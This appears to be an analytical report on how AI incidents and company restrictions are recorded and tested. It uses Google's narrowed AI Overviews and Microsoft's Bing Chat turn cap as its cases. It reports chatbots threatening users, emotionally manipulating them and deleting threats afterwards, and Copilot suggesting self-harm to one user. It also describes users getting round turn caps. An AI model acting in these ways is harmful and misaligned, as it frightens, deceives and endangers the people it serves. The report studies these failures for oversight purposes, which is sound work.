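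Until someone tests it, the satire limit is more safely called a restriction than a repair. Google's post says only that the company "limited the inclusion" of such content, and nothing in it suggests that if a joke gets past the filter, the model is any less likely to present it as fact. The limit could reasonably be called a repair if Google had taught the system to recognise satire wherever it appears, including on a software company's website, because choosing sources is part of producing an Overview.

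Press summaries described the changes differently from Google's post. Search Engine Land's *Google explains how it is improving its AI Overviews* reported that Google would not adjust Overviews manually. In the post, Google wrote that it doesn't "simply" fix queries one by one, and it also described removing individual answers. The New York Times' *Google Rolls Back A.I. Search Feature After Flubs and Flaws* (2024) presented the health change as a way to offer more careful responses, but "triggering refinements" concern when a response appears, not how careful it is. An account of the changes should therefore use the post's wording.

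The post does not date any individual change or give a failure rate from before or after. It also leaves unclear which questions the new limits for health cover, and they did not stop the system from answering one about which wild mushrooms to eat. O'Brien reports that the Associated Press asked this in the week before the post and again on 31 May, and that an Overview appeared both times. Mary Catherine Aime, a mycologist at Purdue University, found the first mostly correct, but told the agency that it left out information and that the omission could make someone ill or even kill them. She called the second, which was different, still "problematic".

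### Google's two figures

Google reported finding a policy violation on "less than one in every 7 million unique queries" that had produced an Overview. It also wrote that, in its tests, Overviews were "on par" in accuracy with featured snippets, the short extracts from web pages that Google already displayed above its ordinary results.

The first figure counts content that Google considers harmful, obscene or otherwise against its rules. An answer can be wrong without breaking those rules. For example, The New York Times found an Overview stating that Andrew Jackson, who was president in the 1830s, graduated from college in 2005. Google does not say whether the rocks and glue answers counted as violations. The figure also leaves out any violations that Google did not find.

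Counting unique queries leaves out how many people saw each answer. If Overviews appeared on 70 million different queries, Google's rate would mean that fewer than ten of them produced a violation. One of those might have come from a single person and another from 500,000 people, but each would count once. The many queries that only one person ever types also count once each, which makes the total much larger. The figure therefore doesn't measure how likely a user was to see a harmful answer.

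Search Engine Land's summary reported that "only one in every 7 million unique queries" resulted in a violation. This omits the "less than" and the condition that an Overview had appeared, so anyone who copied the figure would be giving a rate for all unique queries.

Google gave no accuracy figures for its comparison with featured snippets. Parity would mean one wrong Overview in a hundred if snippets were right 99% of the time, but one in ten if they were right 90% of the time. Google also did not publish the questions it used or explain how its testers judged an answer that was mostly correct but left out something important, like the first mushroom answer.

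### Outside measurements of the narrowing

On 31 May, The New York Times reported trying all six questions that Google had used to demonstrate the feature at launch and had invited the public to try. Only one still consistently triggered an Overview, a request for science projects to do with a 12-year-old son. A question about cleaning a fabric sofa now led to an ordinary link, and one about coffee stains on carpet produced an extract from a carpet cleaner's website.

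Six questions on one day are a small sample. But the questions about sofas and carpets didn't involve satire, health or hard news, and Google had picked these questions to make the feature look good. If the new limits removed the AI Overviews for them, the limits went well beyond the kinds of query that had embarrassed the company. Google told the newspaper it was not pulling back from the feature for the long term.

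Several companies that sell search-ranking tools measured the trigger rate on a larger scale. They run a list of search terms through Google and count how many produce an Overview. Each term counts equally, however often people search for it, so the results only roughly indicate the share of real searches that produce one.

BrightEdge (2024) reported the largest fall, from 84% to under 15%. The 84% included results where Google only offered to generate a summary, and BrightEdge says Google removed those offers in mid-April, a month before the launch. Much of the fall therefore cannot be a response to the rocks and glue answers. BrightEdge thought Google was probably trying to reduce the risk of incorrect answers. That is possible, but its data show only that the offers disappeared.

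The same problem affects SE Ranking's figures, which Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews showing less often, with less Reddit, data shows* reported as a fall from 64% to 8.71%. According to *AI Overviews Research* (Khromova, 2024), the company ran 100,013 search terms on 3 June, using New York accounts enrolled in Search Labs, and compared the results with a count from 30 January. In January, 18.45% of the terms produced a summary and another 45.1% produced only a "Generate" button. Without the button-only results, the rate fell from 18.45% to 8.71%, or by a little over half.

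Three trackers compared only figures from after the launch, so the end of the trial cannot explain the drop. seoClarity checked 2,700 terms and found Overviews on 17.4% of them between 14 and 30 May and on 7.6% afterwards. BrightEdge measured a fall from 11% to 7% during June, according to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews only show for 7% of queries, a new low*. Search Engine Journal published much lower rates, but they also fell, by about two-thirds in the four weeks after Google's post.

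The table also includes later counts from SE Ranking's *The State of AI Overviews in 2024* and figures from another tracker, ZipTie, which recorded a drop on the release date.

| Measured by | Earlier rate | Later rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrightEdge | 84%, including offers to generate | under 15% (4 June); 7% (end of June) | BrightEdge; Search Engine Land |
| seoClarity | 17.4% (14–30 May) | 7.6% (after 30 May) | Search Engine Land |
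| SE Ranking | 18.45% (30 January) | 8.71% (3 June); 7.47% (July); 12.47% (August) | Khromova; SE Ranking |
| Search Engine Journal | 0.6% desktop, 0.9% mobile (30 May) | 0.2% desktop, 0.3% mobile (28 June) | Search Engine Journal |
| ZipTie | 80% (just before launch) | 8% (mid-June); 11% (August) | ZipTie |

Google disputed BrightEdge's numbers. According to Tech Issues Today, Google spokesperson Ashley Thompson told The Verge that the June figures "do not reflect what we've seen" and appeared to mix Search Labs volunteers with other users. Google also told Fortune that BrightEdge's queries were not a representative sample of its traffic (Roytburg, 2024, *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back*). Both objections are plausible, but Google did not publish its own trigger rate.

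The trackers agree that Overviews became rarer, but their figures for health, where Google had announced specific limits, differ widely. Goodwin reports in *Google AI Overviews visibility drops, only shows for 15% of queries* that BrightEdge found Overviews on 63% of its healthcare terms, down from 76% in January. ZipTie put health at around 50%, and SE Ranking put it at 0.44%. The companies chose different search terms and may have categorized them differently. In SE Ranking's study, for example, the medical site Healthline was the most-cited source under food and drink. Any 2024 trigger rate for health should be reported with the tracker's name, because the highest figure is more than a hundred times the lowest.

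Even after the narrowing, long queries were more likely to get an Overview than short ones. In June, Khromova found Overviews on 5.22% of two-word terms, 13.48% of six-word terms and 18.28% of eight-word terms. Google had blamed uncommon searches for many of the bad answers, and long searches tend to be less common than short ones.

The evidence that Google changed the sources is stronger. BrightEdge found that citations of Reddit in Overviews fell by 85.71% in June, and citations of Quora, a question-and-answer site, by 99.69%. Overviews also became rarer that month, as the trigger rate fell from 11% to 7%. If BrightEdge counted total citations, that alone would account for a 36% drop, but Reddit citations per Overview would still have fallen by more than three-quarters.

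Using Reddit less did not completely stop the glue advice. Roytburg describes a June test by The Verge in which someone asked how much glue to add to pizza and got the same recommendation, this time citing a Business Insider article about the original blunder. When Fortune's reporters tried various searches about pizza, cheese and glue, no Overview appeared, possibly because Google had blocked Overviews for those searches by then.

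## Classifying the event: incident, hazard or near miss

The AI Incident Database files both episodes as "incidents", but the OECD's definition of that term requires actual harm. There is no known case of anyone eating glue because they were seriously following Google's advice, and a user may laugh at a threat that a chatbot cannot carry out. Anyone recording these episodes therefore has to decide whether anyone was harmed, whether the company's restriction should also be recorded, and how many entries to open.

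### Deciding whether there was harm

Under the OECD's definition, psychological harm is enough to make an event an incident. Perset and Aranda set no minimum severity, and only a "serious" incident requires serious harm. One user losing a night's sleep over a threat would arguably be enough. Such harm is hard to show, however, because *Name it to tame it*, also from the OECD, acknowledges that psychological harm can be less tangible and harder to quantify than a financial loss.

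Kevin Roose's conversation is the best candidate for an incident. His New York Times account, headlined "A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled", is a first-hand report of mild distress. There is a rough precedent from 2024, when Microsoft's later chatbot, Copilot, dismissed one user's post-traumatic stress disorder and suggested self-harm. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Issues Harmful and Suicidal Responses to Users* (2024) gives direct psychological harm as the reason for its classification. However, that entry comes from the OECD's automated monitor of press reports, and the OECD warns that the monitor's contents do not represent its official views.

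The evidence of harm is weaker for the people Bing Chat threatened. The AI Incident Database's entry on the threats, *Bing AI Search Tool Reportedly Declared Threats against Users*, names Marvin von Hagen and Seth Lazar as harmed and reproduces their posts. Von Hagen wrote that Sydney "is not pleased" with him. Lazar used his recording to comment on how well ChatGPT had avoided such scandals. Neither post describes fear or distress. The posts show that the chatbot made threats, which could plausibly harm a more vulnerable reader, so on this evidence "hazard" is the safer label for both exchanges.

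"Near miss" fits the Bing Chat and AI Overviews cases poorly. The AI Incident Database accepts near misses as entries, so its editors need a strict test. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires a chain of events that could readily have caused harm but was stopped by something independent of the system. It is a near miss if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. Bing Chat deleted its threats to Lazar after he had already read them. Even if a filter had removed them before he could read them, the exchange would not normally count as a near miss, because the filter would have been a built-in safeguard.

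The glue advice is easier to classify. Atherton and McGregor say a wrong chatbot answer that nobody relied on is usually an "issue", the database's term for a harm that has yet to occur or be detected, or just a product error. Their example of a near miss is a voice-cloning scam in which the victim is about to transfer money when a bank employee steps in. Counting the glue advice as a near miss because readers' common sense prevented the harm would stretch the term well beyond that example, to almost every bad answer.

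| Label | A threat from Bing Chat | Google's glue advice |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | The user reports fear, lost sleep or other distress | Someone ate glue because of the answer and fell ill |
| Near miss | A frightened user was about to do something harmful, and another person intervened | Someone had mixed glue into the sauce, and another person stopped them |
| Hazard only | The user read the threat and was unaffected | People read the advice and ignored it |

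A poison centre's records or a patient's own account of harm could move the glue answer, or later health advice from AI Overviews, into a more serious category in the table. The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026) reports experts' warnings that wrong advice for people with cancer or liver disease could worsen their health or raise mortality. Those warnings are good evidence of a hazard, while a case of a patient getting worse after following the advice would be evidence of an incident.

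The false claim that Barack Obama was a Muslim president is a stronger candidate for "incident" than the glue advice, because misinformation about a person can do damage without anyone acting on it. Perset and Aranda count such damage only in relation to a breach of fundamental rights, and it is debatable whether one more repetition of an old conspiracy theory amounts to that.

Recorders should be wary of classifying an event as an incident because of reputational damage alone. Perset and Aranda also count damage to an organisation's reputation, as a form of harm to property. The OECD's *DPD AI Chatbot Disabled After Swearing and Criticism* (2024) relies on such damage in the case of a delivery firm whose chatbot swore at a customer and wrote poems attacking the firm. By that standard, the Microsoft and Google cases are both incidents, whatever happened to users, because both companies' reputations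 suffered. The label would then depend on publicity. The replies Deepa Gupta complained about in November 2022 would be a hazard because hardly anyone read her complaint, while very similar replies in February 2023 would be an incident because newspapers printed them. Recorders should state who was harmed and how, and separate damage to a company's reputation from harm to its users.

A report can also leave the question open. One of the AI Incident Database's classification schemes has a field for whether an event caused harm or nearly did. The most common value is "unclear/unknown", with 44 incidents, ahead of "harm caused" with 41 and "near miss" with 15.

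### Whether to record the restriction

A turn cap injures nobody, so it cannot be an incident, but it may be evidence of a hazard. A company can see logs that outsiders cannot, and it gives something up when it limits a product people are using, so its actions can show more concern than its statements. Google told the BBC, in *Glue pizza and eat rocks*, that the bad answers were "isolated examples", yet it was narrowing the feature within days. Microsoft likewise played down the chatbot's mirroring of users two days before it capped everyone's conversations. According to GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023), the outbursts had put Microsoft's executives on high alert.

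There is also a practical reason. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists evaluating safety measures as one use of incident reports, and a database can't be used for that if it records the failures but not what the company did about them.

However, companies adjust such products all the time. Microsoft changed Bing Chat's limits repeatedly between February and June 2023, and Google mentioned more than a dozen improvements in a single post. If every adjustment counted as an event, the important ones would be hard to find, and accidents such as the software fault of 6 March 2023 would be counted too.

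A change is worth recording if it takes something away from users and public evidence connects it to a particular failure. The cap of 17 February meets this threshold, as do Google's limits on satire and forum posts, but the fault of 6 March does not. Later increases in the cap belong in the original cap's entry, as updates.

A company may also restrict a product for reasons unrelated to danger. Long conversations are expensive because the software resends the whole transcript with every question. Suppose each turn adds one unit of text. The model then processes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 units in a session of 5 turns and 120 units in a session of 15 turns, which is eight times the text for three times as many questions. Microsoft gave confusion in long sessions as its reason for the cap, but a cap would have saved it money even if the chatbot had behaved well.

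Bad publicity is a more likely motive. Fortune's *ChatGPT inaccuracies causing real harm* (2023) places Microsoft's decision after "a slew of alarming publicity". Gupta's complaint had described similar behaviour three months earlier and no known limit followed, which fits this explanation.

But a company's reason for acting doesn't determine whether there was a hazard. Bad press may explain why Microsoft acted on 17 February and not in November, but the threats were still real. The objection does show that a recorder can't infer a hazard from a restriction alone. In May 2024, Google stopped showing an Overview for a question about cleaning a fabric sofa, though nobody had reported anything wrong with the answer. A recorder also needs a documented failure, as there is for the Bing threats and the glue answer.

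The objection about incentives is harder to answer. If a company that limits its product gets an entry with its name in the title, the next company may limit its product quietly or not at all. This is plausible but hard to test, because unannounced limits leave little trace.

In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) offer a partial reply by proposing that the AI Incident Database add "issues" as a tier below incidents, partly on the model of aviation. In the United States, operators must report aviation accidents, but reporting a less serious "incident" is voluntary unless an authority demands it. Aviation's "incident" is therefore closer to an AI hazard than to an AI incident. If governments begin to penalise companies that hide AI incidents, they argue, a tier that does not presume an incident would give companies a reason to disclose first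 and settle the classification later. Regulators could, for instance, waive penalties for companies that do so. This argument is about future rules and comes with no data on whether companies would respond. It also gives little reason to disclose to a company that faces no penalty for silence.

It probably helps more to record the restriction as a response to an incident, as Atherton and McGregor do. Their list of responses includes containment, such as disabling a feature, and changes in governance, such as restricting access. They add a response to the existing entry instead of opening a new one. For example, if a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, the regulator's notice is added to the record of the obstruction.

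Bing Chat's turn cap and Google's narrowing of AI Overviews are better recorded, with their dates, as part of the failures that preceded them. If a company restricts a product before any failure has become public, there is no incident to attach the restriction to. It would then fit best as an issue, provided there is some evidence of what the company was worried about.

Besides "incident" and "hazard", the OECD's monitor has a third label, "Complementary Information". The OECD's *ChatGPT Search Hallucinates and Misattributes News Sources* (2024) applies it to a study of wrong citations and OpenAI's response to that study. Anyone who searches the monitor only for incidents and hazards could miss a restriction filed under this third label.

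### One entry or several

The AI Incident Database splits Bing Chat's first week into at least four entries. Entry 503 covers threats, entry 477 is *Bing Chat Tentatively Hallucinated in Extended Conversations with Users*, and entry 468 is *ChatGPT-Powered Bing Reportedly Had Problems with Factual Accuracy on Some Controversial Topics*. Entry 511, also about Bing, has an incident date of 12 February 2023. The database groups Google's failures of May 2024 in one entry, number 693, *Google AI Reportedly Delivering Confidently Incorrect and Harmful Information*.

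| Entry | Subject | Incident date | Listed as harmed | How the restriction appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 468 | Bing's accuracy | 7 February 2023 | Bing users | News story on the cap, as an ordinary report |
| 477 | Long Bing conversations | 14 February 2023 | Microsoft | Microsoft's announcement of the cap, as a response |
| 503 | Bing's threats | 14 February 2023 | Von Hagen, Lazar, Bing Chat users, Microsoft, OpenAI | No response attached |
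| 693 | AI Overviews | 14 May 2024 | Google users, the general public | New York Times article, as a response |

These entries do not reliably show what the cap was for. A search for incidents with a response shows that Microsoft responded to a chatbot that made things up and displayed emotions, but not that it responded to threats. Yet the news story filed under accuracy, The Verge's *Microsoft limits Bing chat to five replies* (2023), connects the cap with a chatbot that insulted, lied to and emotionally manipulated users. The entries also overlap, since the same Washington Post article about von Hagen supports both 477 and 503.

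A 2024 copy of entry 477 lists Microsoft as the only harmed party. It doesn't list the users who had the conversations, so a researcher using the entry to count harmed users would find none. The field for the deployer, the company that put the system into use, is blank, although Microsoft deployed Bing Chat.

Entry 693 has the opposite problem, because it labels an article by the reporter Nico Grant as a response. The AI Incident Database's own *Defining an “AI Incident Response”* defines a response as an official public statement from someone allegedly responsible for the system. Google's post of 30 May fits that definition but is not among the entry's seven reports. Official responses are rare in the database, as *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes, so mislabelling one affects any study of them.

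The database has a rule for repeated failures. McGregor and colleagues define a "variant" as an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as a known one. They had in mind systems that fail repeatedly, such as facial recognition at a checkpoint that misidentifies one person after another. Editors could not investigate every misidentification, so they would group the later ones under the first. McGregor and colleagues also proposed identifying each variant by the original incident's number and a number of its own, so that people could still cite a single event.

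A variant must be a separate event, so a second article about the same conversation is only another report. Atherton and McGregor add that if the mechanism differs substantially, editors should normally link the two entries as related instead.

The rule gives no clear answer for Bing Chat because it depends on the cause, and Microsoft offered several. The threats to von Hagen and Lazar look like variants of each other, since they involved the same system and much the same harm. Roose's conversation involved declarations of love, so its harm differs somewhat. If long sessions caused all three, they are at least closely related. If the chatbot threatened von Hagen because it had found his posts about it on the web, his case had a different cause. Until someone establishes the cause, it is safer to link the entries as related.

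A strict reading favours separate entries for the AI Overviews errors. The rocks, glue and Obama answers came from one system but went wrong in different ways, and the Obama answer could also have caused a different kind of harm. But the database's editors put glue and Obama in one entry, together with a report about an error in a Google video-search demonstration. A single entry is defensible if its subject is a flawed launch, but it then needs to show which restriction addressed which error.

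The counts depend heavily on whether editors group errors into one incident or file them separately, so they don't show which product was safer. The editors filed at least four incidents from Bing Chat's first week and one from the launch of AI Overviews. If they had treated Bing Chat as one incident with variants and split Google's three errors, the counts would have been one for Bing Chat and three for AI Overviews.

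The OECD's monitor is inconsistent in how it divides events into entries. It appears to cover one Copilot episode twice, two days apart, since *Microsoft Copilot Chatbot Generates Harmful Responses to Sensitive Prompts* (2024) describes much the same replies as the entry on suicidal responses. Another entry, *Generative AI systems deliver misleading answers, risking trust and safety* (2024), combines Google's glue and rocks answers with an unrelated study in which ChatGPT got 52% of programming questions wrong.

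*The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, published by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, cites more than 1,200 incidents in the AI Incident Database as a sign of how often AI is involved in harmful events. Adding or removing three entries would barely change that total, but it could greatly change a comparison between two companies or products. Atherton and McGregor warn against treating incident counts as safety rates without a measure of exposure, such as the number of conversations or searches.

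When one restriction addresses several failures, it is most useful to give each failure its own entry, link the entries, attach the restriction to each one, and count the restriction only once. Microsoft's cap would then appear in the entries for both the threats and the long conversations.

### The EU AI Act's terms

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines some terms differently from everyday usage, which affects recorders in Europe who want to use legal vocabulary. Under Article 3, a "withdrawal" is a measure to stop an AI system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. A "recall" is a measure to get a system back from those who deploy it, take it out of service or disable its use. If Microsoft had switched Bing Chat off for everyone, that would have been a withdrawal in the everyday sense but closer to a recall under the Act.

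A turn cap is neither, because the user can clear the conversation after the fifth turn and carry on, so the system remains in use. Showing AI Overviews on fewer searches is also neither, because the feature keeps running on the others.

Article 20 has a broader list of corrective actions. A provider whose high-risk system breaks the Act's requirements must bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. Restricting the system could count as bringing it into conformity if the restriction cured the breach. A provider that lowered a turn limit, for example, would have to show that the limited product met the requirement.

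The Act's "serious incident" is also much narrower than an OECD incident. It requires one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Roose's unease falls well short of serious harm to health, and glue advice that nobody followed harmed no one. The definition of a serious incident also excludes near misses and hazards. The item on fundamental rights doesn't require the infringement to be serious, so it is the most likely way for a chatbot's threats against a user to qualify, but whoever records the incident would need evidence that it breached a specific obligation. RadarFirst's *Special Considerations Causality and Severity* (2026) cites the draft guidance and reporting template for serious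 incidents that the European Commission issued in September 2025.

The duties to take corrective action and to report serious incidents fall mainly on providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or policing. A general chatbot or search summary is not high-risk merely because it sometimes gives dangerous answers. The duties for high-risk systems have been postponed to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025. None of these duties applied when Microsoft capped Bing Chat or Google narrowed AI Overviews, because the Act only entered into force afterwards, in August 2024.

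## How to test whether a restriction contains a hazard

A record that links a failure to the company's response still leaves open whether the response worked. Fewer complaints are weak evidence, because complaints also fall when reporters lose interest or when people who enjoyed provoking a chatbot find another one. Four terms separate the possible outcomes:

- Repaired: the failure stays away even without the restriction.
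- Contained: the cause remains, but there is evidence that the restriction keeps exposure down while it stands.
- Displaced: the failure has moved to uses, topics or products that the restriction does not cover.
- Hidden: people see fewer failures, but nothing shows that exposure or the cause has changed.

Calling a hazard "hidden" partly describes the evidence about it. The label can change to "contained" when somebody publishes a good test, even if the company hasn't changed the product.

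### The order of risk controls

Engineers who work on physical products rank safety measures by how far they can rely on them. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who write safety standards, gives this order:

1. Inherently safe design, which removes the source of harm or reduces the risk by changing the product itself.
2. Guards and protective devices, for whatever the design cannot reasonably deal with.
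3. Information for users, such as instructions and warnings.

For the bridge with the rotten beam, the council could replace the beam, put up a barrier too narrow for lorries, or put up a sign. A lorry can knock down the barrier, and its driver can ignore the sign. ISO/IEC ranks design measures first, then guards, then instructions, for much the same reason. Design measures tend to stay effective, but even good guards "can fail or be violated" and users may not follow instructions. Article 9 of the EU AI Act sets out a similar sequence for high-risk systems.

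Repairing an AI system belongs at the top of the list. Turn caps and limits on when an Overview appears are guards, and a notice that AI answers may contain mistakes is a warning. A company could argue that a turn cap also belongs at the top, because ISO/IEC counts changes to a product's "operating characteristics" as inherently safe design, and session length may be one of those characteristics. But guards rank second because people can get around them, and a cap that users can reset with one click has the same weakness.

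Medical device makers follow the same order. BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*, a summary of the industry's risk standard, mentions restricting a device's intended use, for instance by excluding vulnerable patients. This step comes near the end of the process, if the device's remaining risk still outweighs its benefits. Microsoft and Google, by contrast, restricted their products within days of the bad publicity.

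The same standards help judge a restriction afterwards. ISO/IEC breaks risk down into the severity of the harm and its probability. Probability depends on how exposed people are to the hazard, how likely a dangerous event is, and how likely people are to avoid harm when one occurs. A turn cap mostly reduces exposure, and doesn't make a threat on the third turn any less severe.

BSI also distinguishes between checking whether the manufacturer has put a measure in place and checking whether the measure works. A company's announcement is evidence only that the measure is in place. ISO/IEC warns that a small number of accidents "does not necessarily imply a low risk".

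### Why companies restrict first

The hierarchy of controls ranks measures by reliability, not by how long they take. Finding out why a model produces threats and then changing the model may take months, but Microsoft capped the length of Bing Chat conversations ten days after launch.

Mace (2020), who worked at Google, argues in *Generic mitigations* that engineers who run large websites should reduce the damage from a breakdown before they fully understand it. Mace suggests judging a team by how quickly it stops harm to users, and leaving the search for a perfect fix until afterwards. The suggested tools include running a reduced service, blocking a troublesome query and going back to an earlier version. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* gives similar advice, "Stopping the bleeding should be your first priority", but adds that engineers should preserve logs to help them find the cause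 later.

Restrictions are also usually easy to reverse if a company has blocked too much. Microsoft, for example, raised its turn cap after four days.

Restrictions also keep what users value, which can make a company more willing to act. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, a response plan for dangerous AI models, point out that a full shutdown is more likely than a targeted limit to break products that other businesses have built on a model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model that made things up, after three days, when few customers depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate more as models become part of other products. They therefore list milder options, such as resetting a session after a certain number of prompts and capping the number of prompts in a given time, much as Microsoft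 did with Bing Chat.

The comparison with websites has a weakness, because engineers who choose the wrong quick fix for a website soon find out when the site stays broken. In one of Mace's examples, a team moves traffic away from a machine after a faulty update, then sees the same errors 30 minutes later when the next machine updates. A turn cap aimed at the wrong cause, by contrast, can look successful for months, because hostile replies are rare and outsiders can't count them.

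This defence also assumes that a repair will follow. In Mace's account, the team investigates and applies a final fix once users are safe. Google's *Practices* recommends turning off features "temporarily", and O'Brien and colleagues put repairing the model in the last stage of their plan. The defence is therefore good when a restriction is new, but much weaker if the restriction is still in place years later.

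### The five questions

Anyone judging a restriction can work through these questions in order:

1. Does the restriction act on the stated cause?
2. Does it cover the conditions under which failures occurred?
3. Can users get round it or start again?
4. Has the failure moved elsewhere?
5. Does the failure return when the company loosens the restriction?

One test is whether the restriction addresses the cause the company gives for the problem. A turn cap does this if the company blames long conversations, but blocking a word doesn't fix poor training data. Even when the restriction matches the stated cause, it may not contain the hazard, because the company may be wrong about the cause or may prefer an explanation that suits its remedy.

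Known failures can be used to check the company's explanation for a restriction. Suppose reporters have published ten hostile conversations. Six turned hostile after the fifth turn, one did so on the second, and nobody knows the length of the other three. A cap of five turns would have prevented at least six of the ten and at most nine. Published failures are not a random sample, but a restriction that would have missed most of them needs another justification.

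The test should cover ways users could get round the restriction. ISO/IEC expects designers to allow for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the supplier didn't intend but could easily have predicted. Bing Chat users could easily be expected to click "New topic" and continue the same argument, or to paste the old conversation into the new session. Blocks on particular words have gaps too. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) describes a user who got no results for "cannabis" or "marijuana" in their photo library but found the pictures by searching for "hemp". The article relies on that one user's account, and Google had not yet commented.

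A restriction can move a hazard elsewhere, so testers should check neighbouring topics and the company's other products, especially any that share a model or training data. For example, a search company that stops answering medical questions should check whether people now ask its chatbot instead. Testers should also look for new kinds of failure. ISO/IEC tells designers to make sure that a measure against one risk does not create another intolerable one.

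When a company raises a limit, testers can repeat the inputs that used to cause the failure. If the failure returns, the restriction was probably preventing it. If it does not return over many attempts, the company may have repaired the cause, or it may have added a second, unnoticed restriction. The company can lift the limit for only its own testers and publish the results, which avoids experimenting on the public.

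Loosening a restriction can also expose a new failure. In a scenario invented by O'Brien and colleagues, a company lets customers send more prompts per hour after a long period of safe use. This makes automated agents practical for the first time, and someone uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The company brings back the old limit and lifts it months later, after adding other restrictions and better tracking.

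| Outcome | Answers that support it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired | The failure stays away without the restriction | Repeated tests of the same inputs with the restriction lifted |
| Contained | The restriction covers the known conditions, and getting round it is rare or harmless | Exposure before and after, or tests that try to get round it |
| Displaced | The failure appears outside the restriction's reach | Failures in other topics and products, before and after |
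| Hidden | Nobody can answer the questions about conditions and ways round | Only a fall in reported failures |

Two outcomes can occur together, since a company may contain a failure in one product and displace it into another. If failures continue at the old rate, the restriction has not worked and none of the four outcomes applies.

A restriction that doesn't act on the cause of a failure can't repair it, but can still contain it. A verdict of "contained" needs to include the setting and date, such as "contained at a cap of 5 turns in March", because it may stop being true when the cap is raised.

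Outsiders can't distinguish a company that did good work but published nothing from one that did nothing useful, so both get the label "hidden" when evidence is missing. This is harsh on the first company, but it can change the label by releasing its figures.

### A worked example: capping turns

All the numbers in this example are invented. Users start 1,000,000 sessions with a chatbot, and 80% of the remaining sessions continue after each turn. The chance of a hostile reply is 1 in 100,000 on each of turns 1 to 5, 1 in 10,000 on each of turns 6 to 15, and 1 in 1,000 on each later turn.

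The number of sessions that reach turn *k* is 1,000,000 × 0.8ᵏ⁻¹. All of them reach turn 1, 800,000 reach turn 2, 640,000 reach turn 3, and so on. To find the expected number of hostile replies, multiply the sessions that reach each turn by the chance of a hostile reply on that turn, then add up the results:

hostile replies = sum over all turns of (sessions reaching the turn × chance of a hostile reply on it)

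| Position in session | Turns taken | Chance per turn | Hostile replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns 1–5 | 3,361,600 | 1 in 100,000 | 34 |
| Turns 6–15 | 1,462,478 | 1 in 10,000 | 146 |
| Turn 16 onwards | 175,922 | 1 in 1,000 | 176 |
| Total | 5,000,000 | | 356 |

Almost half of the hostile replies come from the 3.5% of turns that fall after the fifteenth. If users stop when they reach the limit, different caps have these effects:

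| Cap | Hostile replies left | Sessions cut short |
|---|---|---|
| 5 turns | 34 | 327,680 |
| 10 turns | 144 | 107,374 |
| 20 turns | 298 | 11,529 |
| 30 turns | 350 | 1,238 |
| none | 356 | 0 |

A cap of 5 turns prevents about nine in ten hostile replies but interrupts a third of all sessions. A cap of 20 interrupts hardly anyone, but 84% of the hostile replies remain. A company that moves from 5 to 20 therefore loses most of the protection, unless it has repaired something in the meantime. A record that lists only "turn cap in place" would not show this change, because the product would still have a cap.

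Now suppose that everyone who reaches the limit of 5 carries on in new sessions until they have had as many turns as before. There are still 5,000,000 turns, but each is among the first five of its session. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, that gives 50 hostile replies. Restarting weakens the cap only slightly because, in this example, the length of the conversation causes the hostile replies.

A turn cap prevents no hostile replies if their likelihood doesn't depend on conversation length and users carry on in new sessions. Suppose the chance is 1 in 10,000 on every turn, perhaps because certain questions set the chatbot off whenever they come up. Without a cap, 5,000,000 turns produce 500 hostile replies, and a cap of 5 turns per session leaves that number unchanged if users take the same total number of turns.

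If those users gave up at the limit instead, the total would fall by a third, to 336. A company could easily present that drop as proof that long conversations were the problem, when people had just talked to the chatbot less.

The rate of hostile replies per turn distinguishes the two cases. If the risk is the same at every turn, the rate is 1 in 10,000 both before and after the cap. If long sessions cause the hostility, the rate falls from about 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 100,000. A company that wants to show that its cap worked should therefore publish hostile replies per turn, by position in the session, along with the total.

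Real users would not behave this neatly. Someone in the middle of an argument with a chatbot may be more likely than others to continue, and someone who pastes the old conversation into a new session restores the risk of a long session on turn 1. The later section on Bing Chat's limits considers which of these patterns fits the published evidence.

### A worked example: narrowing search answers

For an AI search summary, the calculation is simpler:

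wrong answers shown = searches × trigger rate × error rate

The error rate here is the share of displayed answers that are wrong. These numbers, also invented, are for a search engine that handles 1 billion searches in some period.

| Stage | Trigger rate | Error rate | Wrong answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the restriction | 10% | 10% | 10 million |
| After narrowing | 5% | 8% | 4 million |
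| After later growth | 20% | 8% | 16 million |

Narrowing reduces the wrong answers by 60%, mostly by lowering the trigger rate. If the error rate had stayed at 10%, halving the trigger rate would still have cut wrong answers from 10 million to 5 million.

The company then shows answers on more searches. It has kept all of its improvement in accuracy and can truthfully report a lower error rate than before the scandal, but its users now see 6 million more wrong answers than they did at the start. At an error rate of 8%, the number of wrong answers exceeds the original 10 million once the trigger rate goes above 12.5%. By then, a judgement made just after the narrowing would be out of date. The later section on AI Overviews covers whether something similar happened to Google.

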